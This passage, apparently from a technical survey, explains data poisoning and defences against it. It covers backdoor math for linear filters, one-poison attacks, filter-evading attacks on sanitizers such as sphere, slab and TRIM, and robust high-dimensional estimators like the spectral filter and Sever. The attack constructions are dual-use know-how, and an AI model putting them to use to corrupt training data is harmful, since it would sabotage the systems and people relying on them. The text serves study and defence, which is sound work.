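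$$\sum_{i=1}^{n+m} \big(y_i - \theta\cdot x_i - w z_i\big)^2 + \lambda w^2,$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ discourages a large weight on the invented word. At the minimum the slope with respect to $w$ is zero. Clean messages have $z=0$ and drop out of that condition, which leaves

$$w = \frac{m}{m+\lambda}\,\bar r,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of $y_i - \theta\cdot x_i$ over the poisoned messages. If there are many clean messages, they keep $\theta$ close to its clean value. Say the ordinary features give spam an average score of $-1$. The attacker's label is $+1$, so $\bar r = 2$.

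With $m=10$ and $\lambda=10$, the weight is $w=1$. Adding the word to a typical spam message raises its score from $-1$ to 0, which is on the boundary, and one more poisoned message would move the score past it. With $m=10$ and $\lambda=1{,}000$, the weight is only about 0.02 and the message still counts as spam. The attacker would then need more than 1,000 poisoned messages to cross the boundary.

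The formula does not include the number of clean messages, so for a fixed $\lambda$, ten poisoned messages have the same effect among a million clean ones as among ten thousand. However, many developers minimise the average loss plus a fixed penalty $\mu$, which is the same as setting $\lambda = \mu(n+m)$. With $\mu = 0.001$, $\lambda$ is about 10 for ten thousand messages and about 1,000 for a million. The weight is then $\bar r\,\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\mu)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the contamination fraction, so it depends on the share of poisoned messages rather than their number.

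Clean messages that contain the trigger can also weaken the attack. If a share $q$ of the $n$ clean messages include the word and the filter already scores them correctly on average, the denominator becomes $m + qn + \lambda$. If 0.1% of a million clean messages contain the word, they protect the filter as well as a penalty of 1,000 would.

Neural networks are not linear, but the formula matches two experimental results. When the labels are correct and the model already predicts them, $\bar r$ is close to zero, so the weight stays small however many poisoned points there are. Turner and colleagues in effect increased $\bar r$ by making the pictures hard to classify. A trigger of strength $a$ adds $aw$ to the score, which suggests that an attacker can make up for a small weight with a stronger trigger at test time. Chen and colleagues blended a cartoon into 115 training pictures at 5% opacity.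 The attack succeeded 24% of the time when the cartoon appeared in test pictures at 10% opacity, and 75% of the time at 20%.

A stronger trigger in the training data also helps the attacker. If $z$ equals $a$ on the poisoned points, each of them counts as $a^2$ points, so one is enough once $a^2$ exceeds $\lambda$. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for a support vector machine without the constant $b$. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, one poisoned point in that direction with length greater than $1/\sqrt{C}$ plants a backdoor, however many clean points there are. The best classifier for the poisoned data then makes the same predictions on clean data as the best classifier without that point.

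An attacker who does not know of an unused direction can pick one at random, but has to use a much longer point. Peinemann and colleagues show that it is enough for the length $r$ to satisfy

$$r > \tfrac12\Big(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\Big),$$

where $R$ is the length of the longest clean example and $\tau$ limits how closely any clean example lines up with the chosen direction. For 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10 size, this comes to more than 4,000 times $R$, so the poisoned point could not be a real picture. In their experiments, much shorter points were enough. They also prove a version for neural networks, if the layers are wide enough and training changes the initial random weights only to a limited extent. They did not study whether a defender would notice the point.

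### Spare capacity

The toy filter can learn the backdoor because it has a weight that is never used on the clean data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turn this idea into a general condition. Their problem has two labels, and some rule $h^*$ in the learner's set $\mathcal H$ classifies every input correctly. The learner picks a rule from $\mathcal H$ with the fewest errors on the training set. The attacker knows the clean distribution and $h^*$, and adds triggered examples with false labels. The trigger must not change an input's true label.

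They define memorisation capacity as the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs to which rules in $\mathcal H$ can assign every combination of labels while agreeing with $h^*$ on clean data with probability one. For a backdoor, the relevant set contains the triggered versions of all inputs in the class the attacker wants misclassified. If the learner can memorise at least one such set, a successful attack exists, and if it can memorise $k$ of them, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once. If it can memorise none, no attack meets their definition of success.

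Linear classifiers show both cases. If clean data with $d$ features vary in only $s$ directions, the capacity is at least $d-s$. But if clean data fill a convex region that contains every possible input, the capacity is zero, because any change to the boundary changes the predictions on some clean data. More flexible rules can have spare capacity even when clean data fill the whole space. For example, if a rule on the interval from 0 to 1 may switch labels more often than the true rule does, two extra switches can create an exception at a single point, which a random clean input has zero probability of hitting.

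The theory explains when backdoors are possible better than how many poisoned points they take. Apart from a constant factor, the number that Manoj and Blum prove sufficient is

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the attack fails altogether, $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which it may fail, and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)$ measures how flexible the rules are. Like the toy model with a fixed penalty, this depends on the number of poisoned points and not on their share. For a linear classifier with the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 picture, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)$ is about 3,000. Allowing failure on 5% of triggered inputs then gives a figure of about 60,000, more than the whole training set.

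The impossibility result is also narrow, because it rules out only attacks that both work however much clean data the developer collects and let the learner fit every poisoned point without error. Even when the capacity is zero, an attack may still succeed if the data set is limited or the attacker accepts a small loss of accuracy on clean data.

Adversarial training can help if the developer knows all the possible triggers and trains against them. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, this either produces a classifier that resists those triggers or ends with a high training loss, which is a sign of tampering. In their MNIST experiments, the loss rose with the share of poisoned images. They also prove that, when a small enough fraction of the data is poisoned, any method for learning a classifier that resists backdoors can be turned into a method for filtering poisoned points out of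 the training set, and vice versa.

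## Does removing outliers before training stop poisoning?

A developer who suspects poisoning can remove whatever looks unusual from the training data and train on the rest, which security researchers call data sanitization. This stops crude attacks, but the developer needs a standard for what ordinary data look like, and can often get one only from the poisoned set itself.

Take a filter that discards every measurement more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the clean data are standard normal and the attacker places a share $\varepsilon$ of the final set at the value $x$. These points pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the standard deviation, so their own distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is

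$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,x}{\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)(1+\varepsilon x^2)}} \;<\; \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 10\%$ the right-hand side is 3, so the filter never removes the poisoned points, however far out they lie. Statisticians call it masking when outliers distort the statistics used to detect them. One remedy from robust statistics is to measure distance from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the points from their median). A poisoned point at 100 is then about 130 units out, while clean points are rarely more than 5 units out.

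### Poisoned network traffic

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) used robust statistics to protect a detector of attacks on backbone networks. The detector records the volume of traffic on every link at regular intervals, producing one vector per interval. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which these vectors vary most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when a vector has a large component outside them.

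An attacker who plans to flood one path through the network can send irregular junk traffic along it during training. This raises the variance in the direction of the planned attack, so PCA treats that direction as normal. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) classify this as an integrity attack in *Integrity Attack Case Study*. In the group's early tests, the detector missed 4% of attacks after training on clean traffic and 24% after the attacker had added an average of 10% to the traffic on the links along the path. An attacker who increased the junk by 5% a week had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

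The defence replaced ordinary PCA with a robust version. One such version looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation instead of a large variance. Suppose junk traffic moves 5% of the measurements in some direction to 10, and the rest are standard normal. The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 2.4, but the median absolute deviation rises by only about 6%. Poisoning therefore distorts the robust detector much less, provided most intervals are clean.

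### Robust regression

Regression predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, instead of a class. The usual method, least squares, minimises the sum of the squared errors, so one extreme point can move the fit anywhere. Three older ideas from robust statistics and computer vision limit the effect of such points, but each has a different weakness.

Huber's loss applies the cap in his estimator to regression errors. As in a support vector machine, however, the cap ignores the size of the features. A point with error $r$ pushes the parameters by $\psi(r)\,x$, and only $\psi(r)$ has a limit. For example, when fitting a line through the origin with $k = 1.5$, 100 clean points with $|x| \le 1$ can push with a total force of at most 150. A single poisoned point at $x = 1{,}000$ can push with a force of up to 1,500, so the fitted line must pass within 0.15 of that point's $y$ value, whatever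 that value is. Limiting the range of the features reduces this problem.

Random sample consensus (RANSAC), which Fischler and Bolles published in 1981, fits the model to a few randomly chosen points and counts how many of the others lie close to the result. It repeats this many times and keeps the fit with the most support. At least one of the small samples has to be free of poisoned points. If the model needs $p$ points, a sample is clean with probability about $(1-\varepsilon)^p$, so a 99% chance of drawing a clean one takes about

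$$\frac{\log 0.01}{\log\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^p\big)}$$

attempts. With 20% of the data poisoned, a line through two points needs 5 attempts. A model with 50 parameters needs about 320,000, and one with 100 parameters needs about 23 billion.

TRIM uses all the data to look for the clean part. It fits the model, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats. In effect it searches for the subset $S$ of a given size that a line can fit best:

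$$\min_{\theta,\,S} \;\sum_{i\in S} (y_i - \theta\cdot x_i)^2.$$

Neither step can increase this sum, so the procedure converges, though not necessarily to the best subset. Jagielski and colleagues introduced TRIM in 2018 together with the attacks it was meant to stop. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) explains that one of these attacks optimises poisoned points with gradients. A simpler one pushes the features of each point to the limits of their range and sets $y$ to the end of its range farthest from the model's prediction. Such points have large errors, which is what TRIM looks for. But the developer has to tell TRIM how many points to keep, and in practice nobody knows how many are poisoned.

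### The sphere and the slab

Tests against known attacks cannot rule out a better one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead calculated an approximate limit on the damage from any attack that adds points and has to get past a given filter. They studied two filters for data with two classes. If $\mu_y$ is the centre of class $y$ and $\mu_{-y}$ that of the other class, a point $(x,y)$ passes when

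$$\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert_2 \le r_y \quad\text{(sphere)}, \qquad |\langle x-\mu_y,\; \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y \quad\text{(slab)}.$$

The sphere filter removes points far from the centre of their class in any direction. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centres, where a shift does most to confuse the classes. Steinhardt and colleagues first tested the filters using the true centres. Real developers don't know these, so an attack that succeeds against these filters would probably succeed against a real one too.

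Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of points that pass both filters, and $\varepsilon_d$ the number of poisoned points divided by the number $n$ of clean ones. The loss on new data should be close to the average loss on the clean training data. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poisoned points can only increase the total. The learner minimises this larger total, which gives an approximate limit on the test loss:

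$$M = \max_{D_p\subseteq\mathcal F}\;\min_\theta\;\frac1n\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big],$$

where $D_p$ is the set of poisoned points. This is still hard to calculate, because the attacker can choose any set of points in $\mathcal F$. But the learner's minimum cannot exceed the total for any particular $\theta$. Against a fixed $\theta$, the attacker can do no better than put every poisoned point at the allowed position with the highest loss. For every $\theta$, therefore,

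$$M \;\le\; U(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y) + \varepsilon_d \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

Suppose some $\theta$ has an average clean loss of 0.02, and no allowed point has a loss above 0.2. With 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, $M$ is at most $0.02 + 0.3\times0.2 = 0.08$.

One algorithm finds both a good upper bound on $M$ and a strong attack. In each round it finds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current parameters, adds it to the attack, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the clean data and that point. The upper bound is the lowest value of $U(\theta)$ over all rounds. Training on the clean data plus the collected points gives a lower bound on $M$, since those points are an actual attack. For a convex loss, such as the hinge loss of a support vector machine, the gap between the bounds is at most the algorithm's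 average regret. Regret is the extra loss from adjusting the parameters round by round instead of using the best fixed parameters throughout, and its average shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

The bound assumes that the training set is large enough, and the model regularised enough, for clean training loss to match test loss. It also assumes that the filter doesn't remove clean points that matter much to the model, because the calculation keeps all the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues intended the method for testing a filter during design, since a developer needs clean data to run it.

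They trained support vector machines on 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST and on the 1,800 dog and fish pictures from Koh and Liang's experiment, with each picture represented by 2,048 numbers. When the defence used the true centres, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4% on either set, even with $\varepsilon_d = 30\%$, which makes poisoned points 23% of the final set. The certified limits on the error rate were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. These limits come from bounds on the average hinge loss, which also bound the error rate because a misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1.

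Film reviews were much easier to attack. The IMDB collection has 25,000 training reviews, with 89,527 features that record the words in each. With $\varepsilon_d = 3\%$, the test error rose from 12% to 23%, even though the filters used the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant features. If each of $d$ irrelevant features has a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean point lies about $\sqrt d$ from its centre, so the sphere needs roughly that radius to keep the clean points. With 10,000 such features, the radius is about 100. A poisoned point can lie that far from the centre in a single direction, along which clean points have a standard deviation of only 1. The irrelevant features don't move the class centres any further apart, so they give the attacker more room without helping the developer.

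### When the centres come from poisoned data

A real filter has to estimate the class centres from the data it receives. Suppose the two classes are equally large and the attacker puts every poisoned point at the same place in one of them. With $\varepsilon_d = 30\%$, these points make up $0.3/0.8 = 37.5\%$ of that class, so the estimated centre moves 37.5% of the way towards them. A poisoned point can then pass the filter at up to 1.6 times the sphere's radius from the true centre. With $\varepsilon_d = 3\%$, the factor is only 1.06.

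The slab is easier to distort, because moving one centre also turns the line between the two. In the attack that Steinhardt and colleagues found on the digits, almost all the poisoned points sat in one place, well beyond the centre of the opposite class. They turned the slab so far that they fell inside it. At $\varepsilon_d = 30\%$, the test error rose from 1% to 40%, ten times the worst error with the true centres. For dogs and fish, it rose from 1% to 22%.

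However, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image sets as safe up to $\varepsilon_d = 5\%$. The upper and lower bounds are harder to calculate here because the region $\mathcal F$ changes with the attack, and they are no longer guaranteed to meet. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives an optimal attack, and limits on its effect, for a related detector that also judges new data by their distance from a centre.

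### Attacks designed to pass the filter

A year later, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, asked whether attackers could get past common filters with small amounts of poison. They tested five filters separately, each set to remove 5% of every class. The first two were the sphere and the slab, with estimated centres. The third trained a model on all the data and removed the points with the highest loss. The fourth, like the PCA detector, removed points with a large component outside the main directions of variation. The fifth removed points far from their five nearest neighbours.

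Older attacks failed because they were not designed to evade these filters. The new ones succeeded partly by placing the poisoned points close together. Each poisoned point then has near neighbours, so the last filter does not flag it. A tight group also has a strong pull on the model's fit, which lowers the group's loss, and it can make its direction one of the main directions of variation. Koh and colleagues proved that, in principle, grouping the points need not weaken the attack. For a support vector machine or logistic regression with two classes, if the filter allows a fixed convex region for each class, copies of just two points, one per class, can achieve whatever an attack with many different points can.

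The sphere and the slab are less sensitive to groups of poisoned points, because 3% of poison barely moves the centres. The attacks against them searched for the most damaging points inside the allowed region. The fastest attack first chose bad parameters, then looked for allowed points that would lead training to them. Lu and colleagues later followed the same steps in gradient canceling.

The results below are for a linear support vector machine with $\varepsilon_d = 3\%$. Where the filters differed, the error given is for the filter that worked best.

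| Data | Training examples | Features | Clean error | Error after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron email (spam) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

The attacks had little effect on the 1s and 7s, as the earlier bounds predicted, but they raised the error on all ten digits from 7.5% to 13.7%.

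Stronger regularisation usually increased the damage, whereas in the toy spam filter described earlier, a larger penalty weakened the backdoor. Koh and colleagues suggest that a heavily regularised model cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned points, so it fits the clean ones less well. The filter based on loss greatly reduced the damage when the attacker misjudged the training method, either because the developer used logistic loss instead of hinge loss or because the developer stopped after one pass through the data. In these cases, the attacks still worked against the other four filters.

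These attackers had the advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test set and the training method, and of choosing the labels of the poisoned points. Many of the poisoned emails would look odd to a person, since a list of word counts need not correspond to any sensible message. The experiments therefore show the weakness of automatic filters, which developers use when there is too much data to read.

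### Poison within the ordinary scatter

In regression, a poisoned point can do harm without being an outlier. In the simplest case, the model predicts one constant. The clean values are standard normal, so the right answer is 0, and the attacker places 20% of the final set at 1. Without a defence, this moves the estimate to 0.2, even though almost a third of the clean points lie further from 0 than the poisoned points do.

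TRIM makes this worse, even if the developer knows that exactly 20% of the points are poisoned. The poisoned points are only 0.8 away from the initial estimate of 0.2, so the 20% of points with the largest errors are all clean. About twice as many of these clean points lie below the estimate as above it, because the estimate has already moved up. Discarding them raises the estimate to 0.34, and repeating the procedure raises it to about 0.44, an error more than twice as large as with no defence.

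Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same effect on real data. Their attacker maximises

$$\alpha\,\cdot(\text{error on clean data}) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\cdot(\text{risk of detection}),$$

after scaling both terms to similar sizes. The risk is low for points about one standard deviation of the ordinary errors above or below the clean fit. With $\alpha = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ mostly about staying hidden. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

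The linear regression experiments used data about loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. Stealthier attacks did less damage to an undefended model, but filters handled them badly. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the model had larger errors with most defences than with none. The defences included TRIM, Huber's loss and Sever, a filter that looks for outliers among the gradients. Huber's loss did poorly at every setting on all the datasets except the appliance data. Some defences failed even at $\alpha = 1$ once the poisoned share of the final set passed about 15%. The defences also mostly failed against stealthy attacks on neural networks.

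Such large shares are unusual in poisoning research. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that they are realistic for sensor data, because many devices come from the same few suppliers and have the same security flaws. An attacker who can break into one device can break into many with little extra effort.

BayesClean, a defence proposed in the same paper, does not need to know the number of poisoned points. It uses Bayesian regression, which gives a range of likely values for each prediction, and discards points that fall outside the range. Poisoned points that disagree with the clean data make the range wider, so the filter does not discard a fixed number of genuine points as TRIM does. BayesClean did better than most other defences when more than 20–30% of the data were poisoned, and about as well when the share was low. The attacks in these tests did not target BayesClean specifically,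 so it may do worse against an attacker who knows about it. A method that compares the training data with a small trusted set also did well, except on house prices.

### When a filter is enough

Filtering protects average accuracy best when the classes are far apart compared with the spread of the clean data, few features are irrelevant, and the poisoned share is small. The 1s and 7s meet all three conditions at $\varepsilon_d = 3\%$, so a poisoned point close enough to its class to pass the filter is too far from the boundary to move it much. The film reviews do not meet the first two, and removing more points does not solve the problem, because genuine reviews are spread out as widely as the poisoned ones. A developer who has clean data of the same kind can use the algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues to find out in advance which case applies, at least for models with a convex loss.

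A targeted attack can succeed even where the filter protects average accuracy. For example, outlier filters could hardly detect the poisoned images that Geiping and colleagues made with gradient matching. The certified limit of 7% error on the 1s and 7s would allow about 150 errors among the 2,163 test digits, and the attacker's target could be one of them. Certificates based on votes among separately trained models cover individual predictions rather than average error.

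## How can an estimator stay accurate when the data have thousands of dimensions?

Outlier filters did worst on the film reviews, which have the most features. The same difficulty affects a simpler task, finding the centre of a cloud of points. In one dimension, the median does this well. Suppose instead that the clean data have $d = 10{,}000$ independent coordinates, each standard normal, and that an attacker adds points until they make up 5% of the final set. The median of each coordinate then moves by at most 0.066. But every poisoned point has a value in every coordinate, so the attacker can shift all 10,000 medians at once, for a total error of $0.066 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 6.6$. The ordinary mean of a million clean points would typically be only about 0.1 from the centre.

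The poisoned points need not look unusual. Suppose they all lie at $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. In each coordinate they are one standard deviation from the centre, and almost a third of the clean values are further out than that. Their distance from the centre is $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, which is also the typical distance of a clean point, so a filter like the sphere cannot separate them from the clean points. They move the mean by 0.05 in each coordinate, or 5 in total, and they move the coordinate-wise median even further.

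The geometric median, another generalisation of the median, is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Every data point pulls on it with the same force, however far away it lies. In the example, the poisoned points all pull in one direction, with a combined force of 0.05. The clean points surround the estimate at a distance of about 100, so their pulls nearly cancel. If the estimate moves a distance $\delta$ from the centre, they pull it back with a force of only about $0.95 \times \delta/100$. The two forces balance at $\delta \approx 5.3$. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) proves that the error of the geometric median can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

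### Tukey's median

In the 1970s Tukey proposed a median that accounts for every direction, not only the coordinate axes. Any flat boundary through a point divides the data in two, and the point's depth is the smallest share of the data that any such boundary leaves on one side. Tukey's median is the point with the greatest depth.

To see why it is accurate, suppose again that added points make up 5% of a very large sample. Any cut through the true centre leaves half the clean data on each side, which is 47.5% of the whole set. The deepest point must therefore have a depth of at least 47.5%. If it lies at a distance $\delta$ from the true centre, make the cut at right angles to the line between them. The far side then contains a share $1-\Phi(\delta)$ of the clean data and, at most, all the poisoned points, so

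$$0.95\,\big(1-\Phi(\delta)\big) + 0.05 \;\ge\; 0.475.$$

This gives $\delta \le 0.13$. The number of dimensions does not appear in the calculation, so the limit is the same for 10,000 coordinates as for one.

But nobody knows how to compute Tukey's median quickly. Finding it exactly is NP-hard in general, so a fast method would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Approximate methods become less accurate as the dimension grows. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe another method that takes a one-dimensional median along each of many directions and combines the results. Its accuracy is similar to that of Tukey's median, but the number of directions grows exponentially with $d$. If the number doubled with each added dimension, 100 dimensions would need about $10^{30}$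 directions.

For decades, the estimators that stayed accurate in high dimensions were infeasible to compute, so statisticians had to use faster ones that were inaccurate. Huber complained in 1997 that the robust methods of the time could not handle even a medium-sized regression with 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

### Poison that moves the mean also raises the variance

In 2016, Lai and colleagues found a way around this, as did Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, working independently, in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. Both groups used the fact that a small share of points can move the mean a long way only if they lie far out in a common direction, which raises the variance in that direction.

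Choose any direction and measure every point's position along it. Let $m_c$ and $s_c^2$ be the mean and variance of the clean points and $m_p$ and $s_p^2$ those of the poisoned points. The variance of the whole set is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,s_c^2 + \varepsilon\, s_p^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,(m_p-m_c)^2.$$

The poisoned points shift the overall mean by $\delta = \varepsilon(m_p - m_c)$. Substituting this into the last term gives

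$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

If 5% of the data shift the mean by 1 in some direction, they add at least $0.95/0.05 = 19$ to a variance that should be about 1. The points at $(1,1,\dots,1)$ shift the mean by 5 along the diagonal, so they add $19 \times 5^2 = 475$ to the variance in that direction, which makes the attack easy to detect. The variance of each coordinate is 0.9975, slightly less than for clean data, so checking the coordinates one at a time would miss the attack.

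A developer can compute the direction from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which lists the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. The variance along a direction $v$ of length 1 is $v^\top \Sigma v$. Standard software can find the direction that maximises this, which is also the first direction PCA finds. The traffic detector in *Antidote* treated high variance as a sign of normal traffic, but here unexpectedly high variance is evidence of poisoning.

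Conversely, if the variance is close to 1 in every direction, the mean must be close to the centre, wherever the poisoned points are. The developer can therefore leave some of them in. Poisoned points scattered in random directions at a distance of 100 from the centre may be impossible to distinguish from clean ones, but their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

How far an attacker can shift the mean without changing the variance depends on whether they add or replace points. An attacker who adds 5% and keeps the variance at 1 can shift the mean by at most 0.051. One who replaces 5% can first delete the clean points at both ends, which reduces the variance of the remaining clean points from 1 to about 0.76. Placing the poisoned points 2.4 standard deviations from the clean mean, all on the same side, then brings the variance back to 1 and shifts the mean by 0.12.

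### The spectral filter

A large variance in one direction shows that something is wrong, but the mean may have moved in a different direction. Lai and colleagues describe an attacker who places a tenth of the poisoned points as a decoy at opposite ends of one axis, where they raise the variance without moving the mean. The remaining points sit closer in, at right angles to that axis, and shift the mean. The direction of greatest variance then gives no information about the shift.

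Diakonikolas and colleagues' spectral filter handles decoys by filtering the data repeatedly. Decoys are poisoned points too, so removing them reduces the contamination.

1. Discard points that lie much further out than clean data could.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points, and find the direction $v$ of greatest variance.
3. If the variance along $v$ is close to what clean data would produce, return the mean.
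4. Otherwise, give each point a score equal to its squared distance from the mean along $v$. Remove the points with scores above a threshold and return to step 2.

The threshold in step 4 depends on what the developer knows about the clean data. If the clean data are normally distributed, the share of points more than $t$ standard deviations from the mean falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. When the variance is too large, there must be some distance beyond which the data contain several times as many points as a normal distribution would produce. Most points beyond that distance are poisoned, so the filter removes every point beyond it.

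If the developer knows only a limit on the variance, the filter picks the threshold uniformly at random between zero and the highest score, so a point's chance of removal is proportional to its score. In the example, the overall mean lies 5 along the diagonal. The poisoned points lie 95 beyond it and score $95^2 = 9{,}025$, while the clean points average 26. The 5% of points that are poisoned therefore account for about 95% of the total score. A random threshold removes all of them in one round and removes no clean points about 99 times out of 100.

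In harder cases, the filter also removes clean points. But as long as the variance is too large, the poisoned points account for at least half of the total score, so each round removes on average at least as many poisoned points as clean ones. Since there are only $\varepsilon n$ poisoned points, with good probability the filter removes at most on the order of $\varepsilon n$ clean points.

Such losses do limited harm if the clean data have what Diakonikolas and Kane call stability, meaning that deleting any small share of them barely changes their mean or variance in any direction. For normal data, deleting the top 5% of points along one direction moves the mean by 0.11 standard deviations in that direction. A large enough normal sample is, with high probability, stable in every direction at once.

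Lai and colleagues avoid the decoy differently. After discarding distant points, they sort the directions by variance and use the ordinary mean in the half with the least. The mean is accurate there because no remaining point is very far out, so the attacker cannot raise the variance in most directions at once. They then repeat the procedure on the other half until one dimension is left, where they take the median. For 10,000 dimensions this takes about 14 rounds. Each round adds a small error at right angles to the others, so the total grows with the square root of the number of rounds, or $\sqrt{\log d}$. They report that their program took at most a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions.

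Klivans, Long and Servedio looked for outliers along the direction of greatest variance before either group did, in 2009, to learn linear classifiers under malicious noise. Their filter was stricter about not removing clean points, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

### What the filter guarantees, and what no estimator can

The table compares the errors for normal data with variance 1 in every direction. It leaves out constant factors, which the theorems do not specify, so the last column shows only the scale of the error.

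| Estimator | Order of error | Computing time | For $d = 10{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 5\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ | short | 5 |
| Geometric median | $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ | short | 5 |
| Lai and colleagues | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log d}$ | polynomial | 0.15 |
| Spectral filter | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ | polynomial | 0.09 |
| Tukey's median | $\varepsilon$ | exponential, as far as anyone knows | 0.05 |

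"Polynomial" means that the time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. The filter's guarantee holds under strong contamination. If the developer knows only that the variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the filter's error is of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, or about $0.22\sigma$ for 5% poisoning. This error also doesn't depend on the dimension.

No estimator can reduce these errors to zero, even with unlimited data. When an attacker supplies 5% of the data, two normal distributions with means 0.132 apart can produce exactly the same contaminated distribution, so any estimate is off by at least 0.066 for one of them. In one dimension, the median achieves this minimum error.

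The unavoidable error is larger when the clean data may have heavy tails. In a data set with 95% of its points at 0 and 5% at 4.47, the 5% may be poison, in which case the true mean is 0. They may also be genuine, in which case the true mean is 0.22 and the variance is still below 1. The data are identical in both cases, so every estimator must be wrong by at least 0.11 in one of them. The same reasoning gives a general lower limit on the error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which the filter matches up to a constant. Hampel warned about the same problem with average incomes.

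For normal data, the filter's error is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, while the best possible error is of order $\varepsilon$. Whether a fast algorithm can close this gap seems to depend on whether the attacker can replace points or only add them. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, a more elaborate filter reaches order $\varepsilon$ when the attacker can only add points. Under strong contamination, where the attacker can also replace points, any statistical query algorithm with a smaller error than the ordinary filter needs more than polynomial time. This lower bound does not cover every algorithm, but it covers most methods people use for such problems.

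The guarantees require a lot of data. For normal data with known covariance, the filter needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ points, which is 4 million in the example, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Also estimating an unknown covariance takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ points, or 40 billion.

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) report that a straightforward implementation of the first version of the filter often removed no outliers, because its thresholds were too cautious. They proved that the filter needs fewer samples than the first analysis required, and adjusted the thresholds by experiment. On artificial data with up to hundreds of dimensions, the filter's error was then almost the same as the error from random sampling alone, while the errors of earlier methods grew with the dimension. The researchers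 also tested the filter on genetic data from Europeans, whose two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of Europe. A few corrupted samples made the map unrecognisable, and filtering restored it.

Researchers are still extending this theory. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of progress and open problems, cites studies of normal means under other forms of contamination. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) deals with confidence sets, regions meant to contain the true value with a stated probability.

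### From means to trained models

A mean by itself is of little use to most developers, who want a trained model. But training follows the average gradient of the examples, so a poisoner has to change that average to change the model. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) applies the spectral filter to the gradients.

Sever first trains the model in the usual way on all the data. When training finishes, it computes each example's gradient at the final parameters, subtracts the average, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. An example's score is the square of its component in that direction. Sever removes examples with high scores, retrains on the rest, and repeats until the filter finds nothing more to remove. Filtering after training is faster than robustly estimating the average gradient at every training step, because a round of filtering takes longer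 than a training step and the filter removes points in only a few rounds anyway.

Sever is well suited to countering the gradient canceling attack described earlier, although it predates that attack. To hold a model at parameters where the clean data have an average gradient of length $g$, poisoned points that make up 5% of the training set must have an average gradient of length $19g$ in the opposite direction. These gradients produce a large variance unless $g$ is small.

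Sever's main theorem makes this precise. Suppose that, for all parameters, the clean gradients have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction and their average is within $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the true average gradient. Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns parameters at which

$$\lVert \text{true average gradient} \rVert \;\le\; \gamma + O(\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon),$$

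where $\gamma$ is the length of gradient at which the ordinary training procedure stops. The bound, which applies when the parameters are unrestricted, does not depend on the number of parameters.

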